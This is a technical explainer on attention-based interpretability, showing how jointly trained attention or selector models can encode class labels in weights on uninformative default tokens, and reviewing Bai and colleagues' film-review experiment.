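# How attention models can encode labels in attention to default tokens

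## Attention weights, default tokens and the reading of weights as importance

An attention layer is a part of a neural network that sets how much each piece of an input, such as each word of a sentence, contributes to the network's next computation. It gives each piece a number, called its *attention weight*, and the weights for one input add up to 1. To explain why a network classified a text as it did, people often treat the heavily weighted words as the important ones.

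Reading attention weights as importance can mislead because engineers usually train an attention layer together with the part of the network that receives its output, and the layer can learn to signal the label to that part through the token it weights. For example, it might put its weight on one filler token in positive film reviews and on another in negative ones. Both fillers appear in every review, so neither carries any information about the film, but the choice between them reveals the label. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls this a *combinatorial shortcut*.

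### Queries, keys and values

Attention came into deep learning in 2014, through machine translation. Translation networks then compressed each source sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and their output got worse quickly as sentences grew longer. *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (de Santana Correia and Colombini, 2021) describes the solution, which was to keep one vector per source word and compute a new weighted mixture of these vectors for each word of the translation.

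Suppose a network that labels reviews positive or negative receives the review "The acting was superb". The network splits the text into tokens, here one per word, and turns each token into a vector. The attention layer computes two more vectors from each of these, a *key* for matching and a *value* that holds the content to pass on. The layer matches the keys against another vector, the *query*, which in a classifier may be a summary of the whole text. To do this, it takes the dot product of the query with each key, which is large when the two point the same way, and divides it by the square root of the number of entries in a key.

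Suppose the four scores come out at 0, 1, 0 and 3. The softmax function raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81. The output is the sum of the four values, each multiplied by its weight, so it consists mostly of the value of "superb". Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write the computation for many queries at once:

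Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key. Many older text classifiers compute the scores with a small trained network instead of the dot product, but keep the softmax and the weighted sum.

This is *soft attention*, in which every position gets a fractional weight. Because a softmax never returns exactly zero, every token contributes at least slightly to the output. *Hard attention* keeps some positions and removes the rest. In the example, it might give "superb" a weight of 1 and the other three words a weight of 0. Hard attention is awkward to train because switching between keeping and dropping a word has no useful gradient, so practitioners often train with a smooth approximation.

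Bai and colleagues cover both kinds with one formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = Mask(Q, K) ⊙ V

The *mask* is the vector of weights, or of zeros and ones, and the symbol ⊙ means that each value is multiplied by its own entry in the mask. The result is still a sequence, with one scaled vector per position. Some networks then add these vectors into a single one, which is called *sum pooling* and discards their order. Others pass the scaled sequence to a further encoder, a trained network that processes the positions in order and can detect which vectors are at full size and which are close to zero.

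### Tokens that carry no information about the label

Not every token in an input comes from the text. Networks process texts in batches, and a batch is a rectangular array, so all its rows need the same length. Programmers therefore fill up the short texts with *padding tokens*. They also use padding, or plain zeros, to stand in for words that they have removed. BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, needs *separator tokens* as well, which mark where one stretch of text ends and the next begins. (BERT puts a surprisingly large share of its attention on them.)

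A *default token* appears at a known position in every example, so its content gives no information about the label. Separators at the end of each input are default tokens, as are tokens that an experimenter adds on purpose, such as the four single letters Bai and colleagues used. Padding almost qualifies because its content is always the same, but the amount of padding varies with the length of the text, and a full-length text has none.

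An attention layer treats a default token like any other position. It computes a key and a value from the token's vector, uses the key to compute a score, and applies the softmax to turn that score into a positive weight. To exclude the position, a programmer has to mask it by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. Masking is common but not universal for padding. Separators are usually left unmasked, since the network may need them to tell one segment from the next. The sum of the weights on a set of positions is its *attention mass*, and nothing in this calculation keeps the mass on default tokens small.

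### Selector, predictor and L2X

An attention model can be divided into a *selector*, which reads the input and produces the mask, and a *predictor*, which receives the masked input and outputs the label. *Joint training* adjusts both together, using a single measure of prediction quality. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) uses the same terms for L2X ("learning to explain"), a method where the division is clearer than in an ordinary attention layer.

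Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, built L2X to explain a classifier that already exists. Someone might want to know, for each film review, which ten words drove the classifier's verdict. The L2X selector reads the review and gives every word a score. During training these scores, plus some random noise, go through a softmax so sharp that one word takes nearly all the weight. L2X repeats the draw k times, where k is the number of words to select, and keeps for each word the largest of its k results. The mask that comes out has at most about k entries near 1 and the rest near 0, and it still has gradients. L2X multiplies each word's vector by its mask entry and hands the result to a new network, the predictor g, which tries to reproduce what the classifier said about the full review. Training pushes selector and predictor together towards the maximum of

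E[ Σ P(y | X) · log g(M ⊙ X, y) ]

where X is the review, M the mask, P(y | X) the probability that the existing classifier gives to label y, and the sum runs over the labels. After training, the predictor has done its work. The selector scores a new review, and the k words with the highest scores are the explanation. Chen and colleagues themselves describe one version, which selects a whole sentence from each review, as a hard-attention model.

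Chen and colleagues wanted the content of the selected words to have as much mutual information as possible with the classifier's output, meaning that knowing the words should remove as much uncertainty about the output as possible. The formula above gives a lower bound on that quantity (up to a constant). The bound is exact only if g computes the true probabilities of the output given the selected words, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) attaches the same kind of condition to the information-theoretic reading of L2X. A predictor may not meet this condition during training. In addition, g receives a full-length input with zeros in the gaps, so its input contains the pattern of the gaps as well as the selected words.

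Chen and colleagues tested the explanations by blanking out every word that L2X had not selected and counting how often the original classifier's output stayed the same, a measure they called *post-hoc accuracy*. With ten words kept, the output stayed the same for just over 90% of reviews in IMDB, a collection of film reviews. With four of 49 square patches kept, it stayed the same for 95.8% of images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8. (Bai and colleagues later had L2X select single pixels.) The reviews averaged 231 words, and Chen and colleagues cut or padded each to 400, so a review of average length had 169 padding tokens. L2X's ten selections can include padding tokens, and Bai and colleagues did find some among its selections on another set of reviews.

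### Are the heavily weighted words the important ones?

Reading attention weights as importance requires the assumption, usually unstated, that the attention layer's output contains only the content of the highlighted parts. If it does, later layers can use only that content, so the prediction must be based on the highlighted words. Bai and colleagues call this assumption critical for explanations that rely on attention.

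In 2019 several groups tested whether attention weights can be read as importance. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained text classifiers and question-answering models with a recurrent encoder, which mixes information across the whole text before the attention layer. They compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to each word. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and class, and from 0.48 to 0.84 with a simpler encoder that does not mix words. They also searched for very different weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the trained model's weights highlighted "waste", the substitute weights highlighted "was", and the output was 0.01 both times. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased items at the attention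 layer. Erasing the most heavily weighted item usually left the decision unchanged. For ten of their 16 models with encoders, on more than half of the test texts, erasing items in order of gradient changed the decision after fewer erasures than erasing them in order of attention. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's finding of weak correlations but objected to their substitute weights. A trained component computes a model's attention weights, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole rival models to match the original predictions with different attention. They succeeded, although the rivals' weights could not differ from the originals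 as much as the substitutes had. They then fixed the weights from each model and trained a simpler network on top of them, one that handles each word in isolation. On IMDB, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival's weights. The rival's weights also did far worse on two of the other three datasets. The original weights had evidently captured useful information about the words. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, whether that amounts to explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account of a decision or a faithful one.

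The disagreement has since narrowed but not ended. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention weights is mistaken, and extract from the weights a component that they claim determines the output. Kadem and Zheng regard the weights as a partial signal that needs to be confirmed by an intervention, such as switching off an attention head and measuring what changes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested, and notes that most of the evidence comes from classifiers rather than models that generate text. Meanwhile, applied work such as *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention scores over the sentences of a legal case as a useful explanation, and tests them by deleting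 the highest-scoring sentences.

The dispute over attention was largely about whether weights reflect importance, and label encoding offers a possible reason why they might not. Bai and colleagues propose that if the mask itself carries information that later layers use, the weights will not match the importance of the tokens. Label encoding also makes attention harder to defend. Wiegreffe and Pinter stressed that the attention component and the other layers train together and depend on each other, but this is also what allows a code to form. Their test with the simpler network would not expose a code, because that network trains on the borrowed weights and could learn the code from them. Even an intervention could mislead. If shifting weight from one default token to the other flips the prediction, the weights affect the prediction, but the highlighted tokens explain nothing about the text.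 None of this proves that the 2019 classifiers had learned such a code.

An attention layer can encode labels without filler tokens. Bai and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the layer highlights the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, regardless of what the words are. It passes on only "I" from "I loved every minute" and only "back" from "I want my money back". The layer can make this choice because its query can draw on the whole text. A further encoder then only has to check which end of the sequence is not blank. Sum pooling makes this harder because it discards positions, but Bai and colleagues note that the code can still work, since different words tend to occur at the start and end of a text and many networks add position information to each token's vector. The classifier could be right nearly every time, but reading its weights as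 importance would lead to the conclusion that the word "I" made the first review positive.

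## How attention to uninformative tokens can carry a label

A code built on the first and last words of a text is hard to decode after sum pooling. Default tokens make a code easier to decode because their values are constant, so a predictor can detect them in the pooled sum and infer how much weight each received.

### What a default token adds to the sum

With sum pooling, the predictor receives a single vector

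z = Σ aᵢ vᵢ

where aᵢ is the attention weight at position i and vᵢ is the value there. Suppose position D holds a default token. It adds a_D v_D to the sum. Since v_D never changes, this contribution always points the same way, and only its length varies. A predictor that can detect the direction of v_D can therefore read a_D. The selector computed a_D after looking at the whole text, so a_D can reflect whatever the selector worked out about the text, including the label.

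This assumes that the value at D depends only on the default token's own vector. If an earlier layer has mixed information across positions, as in BERT, the value at D varies with the text and may carry real content.

Take two default tokens, A and B, and values with only two entries: v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1). Let the words of every review average out at (0.5, 0.5), so that they favour neither entry. For a positive review, the selector puts 0.7 of its weight on A and spreads the other 0.3 over the words. The predictor receives

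z = 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.85, 0.15)

For a negative review, the selector puts the 0.7 on B, and the predictor receives (0.15, 0.85). Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 0.7 for positive reviews and −0.7 for negative ones. A linear readout can therefore classify every review correctly from the sign of this difference, without using the words.

Real words would not cancel so neatly. Suppose that their entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the words of one positive review average (0, 1), the most negative value possible. The predictor then receives (0.7, 0.3), which is still on the positive side. With less weight on the default tokens, the code shifts the predictor's input only slightly. If A gets 0.2 and the words get 0.8, the first entry exceeds the second by 0.2 on average, and words whose second entry exceeds their first by an average of 0.25 are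 enough to cancel this difference. But real value vectors have dozens or hundreds of entries, so the readout is more likely to have a direction available in which A and B differ and the words hardly vary.

### What the code depends on

For the code to work, the selector must have information about the label, and its attention weights must vary between examples. The predictor must be able to detect which tokens received the weight, and training must have encouraged it to use that information.

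Bai and colleagues compute the query from the whole review, so their selector can in effect classify the review before it assigns any weight. If the query were instead the same for every review and each key depended only on its own token, the scores of A and B, s_A and s_B, would be constants. The softmax would then fix the ratio of their weights at e^(s_A − s_B), so the selector could no longer switch from A to B.

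The selector can still vary the combined weight on A and B, because the softmax divides by a total that includes the review's words. Suppose words of praise score 3, while A, B and all other words score 0. A and B then get a third of the weight in a four-word review without praise, but only 8% if one of the four words is praise. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) similarly observe that normalising scores over all possible selections in hard attention makes each probability depend on features that the selector leaves out. The weights contain no information about the label if they are random, or if the selector has no access to anything related to the label.

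Attention weights also carry no information about the label if they never change. When A receives 0.7 in every review, it adds (0.7, 0) to every sum, and the predictor can't use a constant to tell the labels apart. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an explanation that always selects the same inputs as a simple example of one that contains no code. Heavy attention to a default token is therefore not enough to show that a model uses a code, because the weight also has to vary with the label.

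Whether the predictor can tell where the weight went depends on the values and on the type of predictor. With a single default token, the selector can only raise or lower its weight. Let v_D be (1, 0), and let the selector give D a weight of 0.7 for positive reviews and almost none for negative ones. The predictor receives (0.85, 0.15) or about (0.5, 0.5), and a readout can separate the two with a threshold halfway between them. This code is less reliable than the one with two tokens, because in negative reviews nearly all the weight falls on the words, whose average varies from review to review. Some other values of v_D give different results:

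- If v_D is (0.5, 0.5), the same as the average word, moving weight between D and the words leaves z where it was, and the readout has nothing to detect.
- If v_D is (0, 0), as with padding made of plain zeros, the predictor receives (0.15, 0.15) or about (0.5, 0.5). The zeros contribute nothing themselves, but they shrink everything else, and the predictor can read the weight from the size of the sum.

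Several default tokens with identical values, such as a row of identical padding tokens, behave like one token after sum pooling. If v_A = v_B, the predictor receives (a_A + a_B) v_A plus the words' contribution, so it can detect the total attention on the pair but not how the selector divided it. The predictor can detect the division if it is an encoder that processes the positions in order, or if the network adds position information to each token's vector, which makes the values differ.

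With hard attention, the filler that replaces removed features can act as a default token. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on sales of hot chocolate in cold weather and of iced drinks in warm weather. The selector should pick the few features that matter, which always include temperature. But it can replace the temperature with 0 on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a 0 there means warm weather. The predictions stay accurate, but temperature appears in the explanations only on cold days. Ellinson and colleagues point out that this code is impossible if the predictor cannot distinguish replaced values from original ones.

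The remaining requirement concerns the predictor's training. If its training masks were unrelated to the label, A was not associated with positive reviews, and the predictor had no reason to treat A as a positive sign. It may still do so by accident. Bai and colleagues used pretrained GloVe word vectors, in which "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the other three letters they used as default tokens are slightly closer to "bad". A predictor that has learned only from words could therefore give "A" a slightly positive score, and a selector trained afterwards could exploit it. Bai and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry is why "A" went to positive reviews and the other letters to negative ones across runs with different starting values.

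A predictor can also learn a code without being trained alongside the selector. Some researchers evaluate a finished explanation method by using it to choose which features to delete, then training a new model on what remains. According to *Don't be fooled* (2023), this procedure can give high scores to methods that encode the label in the locations of the deleted features. To learn the code, the new model only needs training examples in which those locations correlate with the label.

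### Separating content from selection

Puli and colleagues formally define this kind of code for methods that select a subset of the input. In their example, a selector must explain which of a patient's details point to bacterial pneumonia rather than a common cold. It looks at the full medical record and shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely, and hair colour otherwise. Neither detail is medically relevant, but anyone who knows the rule can diagnose the patient from which one it shows.

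A selection therefore gives information in two ways, through the values it shows and through the fact that the selector chose to show them. Write x_v = a for the fact that the features in subset v have the values a, and E_v = 1 for the fact that the selector chose v. The explanation is *encoding* if, for selections that occur with positive probability, the label y still depends on E_v once the values are known. In that case

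P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

A default token's value is constant, so the right-hand side, P(y | x_v = a), is the share of examples with label y. If half of all reviews are positive and the selector shows A only for positive ones, the probability of a positive label is 1 on the left-hand side and 0.5 on the right.

Oosterhuis and colleagues show that a selector leaks nothing about the label or the hidden features if and only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values of the selected features. Since a default token's value never varies, a selector that avoids leaking must show A alone with the same probability for every text.

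They illustrate a leak with two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label equal to their sum. No one should be able to find the sum for certain without seeing both features, yet this selector never shows more than one:

| First feature | Second feature | Label | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | first feature = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | second feature = 1 |
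| 1 | 0 | 1 | second feature = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

If the predictor receives only the second feature and its value is 0, that value alone leaves the label equally likely to be 0 or 1. But this selector reveals a second feature of 0 only when the first feature is 1, so the predictor can infer that the label is 1. An empty input also identifies the label, because the selector hides both features only when both are 0. The predictor is always right, even though the selector removes 62.5% of the feature values.

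These definitions apply to hard attention. With soft attention, the code is in the sizes of the weights, and the question is whether the weights help predict the label better than the content they let through does alone.

### How much information a mask can hold

A selector that keeps exactly k of n positions can produce C(n, k) different masks. If the predictor can tell them all apart, the mask can carry up to log₂ C(n, k) bits, whatever the selected positions contain. Identifying one of K equally likely classes takes log₂ K bits. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, use the same calculation but count masks with up to a given number of selections.

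| Selection | Possible masks | Bits the mask can carry | Bits the label needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 default tokens, two classes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 784 pixels, ten digits | 784 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 of 49 image patches, two digits | 211,876 | 17.7 | 1 |
| 10 of 400 text positions, two classes | about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 64.5 | 1 |

The patches and text positions match the settings that Chen and colleagues used for L2X. In both cases, the mask can hold many times the information needed to specify the label. The choice of one pixel out of 784 can encode the digit with more than six bits left over, so a selector could also encode its confidence. Jethani and colleagues found that L2X can encode the digit with one selected pixel.

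Requiring a shorter explanation does not remove the code. A black-or-white pixel contains at most one bit, but its location can carry 9.6 bits. Selecting only one pixel therefore removes nearly all the content but leaves ample capacity to encode the label. If the training objective also penalises each selected feature, the penalty favours a code because it conveys the label with very few selections.

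These figures are upper limits, and sum pooling lowers them because many masks give the same sum. For example, swapping one padding token for an identical one doesn't change the sum. Soft attention weights can take any value between 0 and 1, so there is no comparable count. In practice, soft attention is limited by how precisely the predictor can determine a weight despite the variation in the words. For two classes, the predictor only needs to distinguish a high weight from a low one, as in the example with A and B.

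### Why joint training finds the code

Bai and colleagues trace the code to the examples from which the predictor learns. They start from an ideal explanation. For a text x with label y, the best mask m is the one that minimises

L(E(Y | x ⊙ m), y)

Here L measures prediction error, and E(Y | x ⊙ m) is the expected label given only the masked text. The best mask therefore shows the parts of the text that best predict the label, within any limit on how much it may show. Finding it requires an accurate estimate of E(Y | X ⊙ M) across texts and masks, which the predictor is meant to provide.

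If masks were paired with texts at random, the predictor could learn an unbiased estimate. A would appear in as many negative reviews as positive ones, and the predictor would learn that A has no bearing on the label. But an attention layer computes each mask from the text that the mask will cover, so the predictor is trained only on the combinations that the selector produces. Bai and colleagues compare this with a medical study that does not assign treatments at random, where the mask is the treatment and the text is the patient. Their example is uranium mining. People who become miners tend to be stronger than average, so comparing lifespans without allowing for this could suggest that the work does no harm.

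The comparison is limited because mining can affect a miner's health, while a mask cannot change whether a review is positive. Highlighting A therefore has no effect on the label, and any link between A and the label in the training examples comes from how the selector assigns masks.

Suppose half the reviews are positive and a hard selector shows the predictor only one letter, A or B. At the start of training, by chance, it shows A for 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. The predictor learns to give a 60% chance of a positive review when it sees A. For a positive review, the usual loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) is then 0.51 with A and 0.92 with B, so training pushes the selector to show A more often. Once it shows A for 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, the predictor learns to raise that chance to 90%, and the loss with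 A falls to 0.11. The selector and the predictor strengthen each other's adjustments. If the masks had been random, the predictor would have kept giving a 50% chance for either letter.

Soft attention has the same feedback, and it shows in the gradients. Let the predictor be a linear readout with weights w, so that its output is r = w · z, and let a high output mean "positive". The effect on r of a small rise in the score sᵢ of token i is

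∂r / ∂sᵢ = aᵢ (w · vᵢ − r)

In a positive review, training adjusts the model to raise r, so it raises the score of every token for which w · vᵢ is greater than the current output, whether or not the token's content is related to the label. Training also moves w towards the vectors that positive reviews produce and away from those that negative reviews produce. If A has slightly more weight in positive reviews, w · v_A grows, which raises A's score in positive reviews. A small difference in the starting values or the word vectors is enough to start this process.

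A default token may also be easier to attend to than an informative word. Its key never changes, so the selector only has to learn to match one default token's key when the query looks positive and another's when it looks negative. To highlight the evidence, it would have to find a different word in each review. This is a plausible but unmeasured reason for training to favor such a code.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe the same feedback in networks where a selector extracts a short passage from a text and a predictor classifies the text from that passage. The predictor is supposed to learn P(Y | Z), the probability of the label given the passage Z. Since all its passages come from one selector g, it learns P(Y | Z, g) instead. A passage that is unrelated to the label in the original data can therefore be closely related to it among the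 passages that g supplies. They show a positive beer review from which the selector extracted only a full stop, though they say they picked this example for the purpose. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a hypothetical code in which the selector extracts a full stop for one label and a comma for the other. Almost every review contains both, so punctuation can play much the same role as default tokens.

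Liu and colleagues also test how easily a predictor learns from meaningless passages. They had a selector keep about 10% of each beer review at random, with no reward for accuracy, and trained a predictor on the fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy, whereas a predictor trained on whole reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the first predictor had learned to treat meaningless patterns as signs of the label. But its accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, and the selector was not trained to match its choices to the label, so the predictor may have memorised chance patterns in its training fragments. The 58% may also understate how much sentiment the fragments contain, since the second predictor had never trained on fragments. The experiment is better evidence that predictors readily fit meaningless patterns than that selectors supply them.

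Among the masks this selector produces, A does indicate a positive label, so a predictor that answers "positive" whenever it sees A is not making an error. Its estimate is "biased", in Bai and colleagues' term, only as a measure of what A's content reveals. An explanation needs that measure because a person looking at the highlighted tokens sees only their content.

By this argument, nothing in joint training pushes the predictor toward the unbiased estimate, but the resulting bias may be small and may not involve default tokens. It could attach instead to first and last words, to punctuation or to the pattern of gaps. If the predictor can already classify nearly every review correctly from the words, the loss is close to zero and a code can reduce it only slightly. Equally accurate predictions from content and from a code have the same loss, so the objective favours neither unless it includes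 something else, such as a penalty on the number of selected features. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network uses its default tokens. In Bai and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, the weights on the four letters differed sharply between positive and negative reviews.

Bai and colleagues are also more permissive than Oosterhuis and colleagues, because they let the ideal mask depend on the label. For a positive review containing both "superb" and "dull", the selector could pick "superb" because that word fits the label, as long as the predictor judges "superb" by its content alone. This is leakage under the condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues set, because the choice depends on something other than the selected word. Both standards rule out the code with A and B.

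### How this differs from ordinary shortcut learning

In ordinary shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the label in its training data. Puli and colleagues mention research that used explanations of this kind to show that systems for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays can rely on signals unrelated to the patient's body. Suppose one such signal is a mark that one hospital prints on its films, and most of the COVID patients in the data came from that hospital. The link between the mark and the disease exists in the data before training starts. A model that relies on the mark is using poor evidence and will probably fail on films from other hospitals. If attention highlights the mark, the explanation is accurate, and it is useful because it exposes the problem.

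In a combinatorial shortcut, the default tokens have no link to the label until the selector creates one. Liu and colleagues write that earlier work dealt mainly with misleading correlations already present in a dataset, whereas they ask whether the selection process can add new ones to a clean dataset. Removing misleading features from the data would not prevent this kind of shortcut. Balancing the dataset so that A appears equally often in both classes would not help either, because A already appears in every example.

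The model may still classify reviews correctly. Its selector could detect that "superb" makes a review positive and put its weight on A, which the predictor would then map to "positive". If someone changed "superb" to "dreadful", the selector would move its weight to B and the prediction would correctly change. The model could be just as accurate on new reviews as one that highlights the right words. But its weights would not explain the prediction, because they would point to A instead of "superb".

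The highlighted token can look meaningful. Puli and colleagues imagine reviews that comment on both a film and the reviewer's day, such as one that calls the film "not great" and the day "terrible". The selector uses "not great" to classify the review as negative, then highlights "terrible" because that word on its own is a stronger sign of a negative review. The prediction is correct, and the explanation looks convincing to anyone who sees only the highlighted word, even though it describes the reviewer's day rather than the film.

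An ordinary shortcut and a combinatorial one can also occur together. In the X-ray example, the selector might classify films by the hospital's mark and encode the result in which corner's blank patch it highlights. Someone checking the highlighted regions would see only blank patches, not the mark that every decision depends on.

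## The default-token experiment on film reviews

In *Why is Attention Not So Interpretable?* (2020), an earlier version of their 2021 paper, Bai, Liang and colleagues tested whether a trained network would use default tokens to encode the label. They built a film-review classifier whose attention layer could attend to only nine positions: the first five tokens of the review and the letters A, B, C and D, which were the same for every review. In one version of the trained network, A received 68% of the attention in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones.

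### How the classifier worked

The network had to label IMDB reviews as positive or negative, with 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. One part of the network read the whole review and turned it into the query, which the attention layer used to divide a total weight of 1 among the nine positions. If a review began "I rented this one on Friday and it was dreadful", the layer could put weight on "I", "rented", "this", "one", "on" and the four letters, but not on "dreadful", even though that word affected the query.

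Bai and colleagues tried two encoders for the weighted tokens, sum pooling and an RCNN (recurrent convolutional neural network), which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2015. An RCNN reads the sequence in both directions and combines each token's vector with summaries of the tokens before and after it. It then takes the largest value of each vector entry across all positions. Unlike a sum, the RCNN's output depends on the order of the tokens.

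Bai and colleagues used pretrained GloVe vectors for the tokens and kept them fixed. Otherwise, training could have changed the vector for "A" until it resembled the vector of a positive word. They trained each model for 25 epochs (passes through the training reviews) with RMSprop, a common variant of gradient descent, and repeated this ten times.

Bai and colleagues reasoned that if an attention layer highlights the important parts of a review, it should give little weight to the letters, which contain no useful information. They also compared the weights in positive and negative reviews, since a difference would suggest that the weights encode the label.

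### The weights on each letter

The table gives the average weights over the ten runs. They come from the training reviews because Bai and colleagues wanted to show how the models fit their data. The column for the five words is 100% minus the letters' total.

| Encoder | Reviews | A | B | C | D | Four letters | Five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum pooling | positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
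| Sum pooling | negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| RCNN | positive | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 17.0% | 83.0% |
| RCNN | negative | 1.3% | 20.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 14.8% |
| *Even split* | *either* | *11.1%* | *11.1%* | *11.1%* | *11.1%* | *44.4%* | *55.6%* |

With sum pooling, the letters received far more than an even share of the weight in both classes. The pooling models gave A two thirds of the weight in positive reviews and almost none in negative ones, where nearly all of it went to B, C and D. This is the code with two default tokens from the earlier example, except that three letters share the role of the second token. The difference between the classes suggests that the weights encode the label. The letters' large share would not show this by itself. The weights have to add up to 1, so if the first five words of a review are useless, a layer may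 put its weight on a letter because this does no harm, but that would give it no reason to choose a different letter for each class.

The RCNN models used the letters differently. Bai and colleagues write that the attention models place more than half of their weight on the default tokens, but the RCNN models placed only 17.0% there in positive reviews. Averaged over the two classes, which are equally common in IMDB, the figure is 51.1%.

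Bai and colleagues describe the RCNN results as similar to those for pooling, and in both, A goes with positive reviews and the other letters with negative ones. But with the RCNN, the total weight on the letters also indicates the class, averaging 17.0% for positive reviews and 85.2% for negative ones. If individual reviews are close to these averages, the predictor could separate most of them by the total alone. With pooling, the totals are 68.3% and 93.5%, so the choice of letter is a much clearer signal than the total.

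On positive reviews, the RCNN puts 83% of its attention weight on real words, which would look reasonable to someone checking the weights. But the predictor may use those words only as a sign that the weight is not on the default letters. If it has learned to predict "negative" from weight on B, C or D, it can predict "positive" from weight on "I rented this one on", whatever the words are. Low attention to default tokens in one class is therefore no evidence that the model uses the content of the words in that class.

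The averages also don't show how the weight was distributed in individual runs. The pooling models may have spread their weight over B, C and D every time. But if four runs had put all of that weight on B, four on C and two on D, the averages would have been about 37%, 37% and 19%, which is very close to the table. Similarly, the RCNN's 16.1% for A could reflect a mild preference in every run, or a weight of about 80% in two runs and none in the other eight.

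### Why A went with positive reviews

In the table, A's weight in negative reviews averages 0.1% over ten pooling runs. Attention weights cannot be negative, so no single run gave A more than about 1.5% in those reviews. Likewise, no run gave B, C or D more than about 2.5% in positive reviews, so none of the ten runs reversed the code.

This agreement is unlikely to be chance, so something must have set A apart from the start. An average of 68.0% for A means at least seven runs used A in positive reviews, since no run can exceed 100%. If the letter in each of those seven runs had been chosen at random from the four, all seven would match about once in 4,000 times.

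Bai and colleagues suggest that a slight asymmetry between the letters' GloVe vectors may be the reason. This fits the feedback in joint training, but they did not test it. One test would be to swap the vectors of A and B and retrain. If the conjecture is right, B should then go with positive reviews. Another would be to give the letters new random vectors for each run. Which letter goes with which class should then vary from run to run, but attention should still differ between the classes.

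The asymmetry may have nothing to do with sentiment. Most of the published GloVe sets contain only lower-case words, and in those sets "A" has the vector of the English article "a". This vector probably differs from those of "b", "c" and "d" in many ways unrelated to sentiment, and any of them could have made A the easiest letter to separate from the rest. With the RCNN, the order of the letters could also matter, because each has different neighbours. These explanations don't affect the main finding, because they concern which letter stands for which class, and a code works equally well either way.

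### What the limit to five words does

The attention layer could attend only to a review's first five words, about 2% of a review of average length. Reviewers often start with how they came to see the film and give their verdict later. The query contains information from the whole review, but that information can reach the predictor only through the attention weights. A network that classifies reviews much better than the first five words allow must therefore be encoding the label in its attention weights.

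Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a predictor can classify 60% of reviews correctly from the first five words, and the query encoder can classify 90% correctly from the whole review. If the predictor's confidence always matches its accuracy, its average loss is 0.67 using the words alone and 0.33 using a perfect code for the query encoder's classification, so the code halves the loss. Now suppose attention may fall on every word, and the content of the highlighted words allows 88% accuracy. The loss without a code is then 0.37, so the same code can reduce it by only about a tenth. Training might still find the code, but the incentive is much weaker.

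The experiment is therefore good evidence that joint training can produce a code in default tokens, but poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary classifiers. Bai and colleagues rightly present it as a simple demonstration that combinatorial shortcuts exist, but they also call these shortcuts "one root cause" of the mismatch between attention and importance that other researchers had found. The models in that earlier research could attend to every word of the text, so the four-letter experiment cannot establish what caused the mismatch in them.

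Whether this network is taking a shortcut is also debatable. The content available to its predictor is not enough to do the task well, so the network uses the only way the rest of the review can affect the prediction. The attention weights would still mislead anyone who reads them as a measure of importance.

### Accuracy, test reviews and the predictor

For this experiment, Bai and colleagues do not report the models' accuracy, the spread between runs, or the attention weights for the test reviews. The accuracy matters most, because 90% on new reviews would mean that the code carried a great deal of real information about the reviews, while 65% could mean that it worked on the training reviews and hardly at all on new ones. A comparison with the same network without letters would show how much the default tokens contributed, although that network might instead encode the label in its weights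 on the five words.

Reporting only training reviews probably exaggerates the class difference, because the query encoder may have memorised many of the labels after 25 epochs. The weights suggest that it did. Suppose a pooling model gives A 68% of the weight whenever its query encoder classifies a review as positive. If the encoder misclassified about 5% of the negative training reviews, A would average 3.4% in negative reviews. The actual average was 0.1%, so under this assumption the encoder misclassified fewer than one negative training review in 400. Classifiers rarely come close to that accuracy on new IMDB reviews. A separate convolutional network that Bai and colleagues trained on IMDB for their tests of L2X reached 96.1% accuracy on the training reviews and 89.0% on the test reviews.

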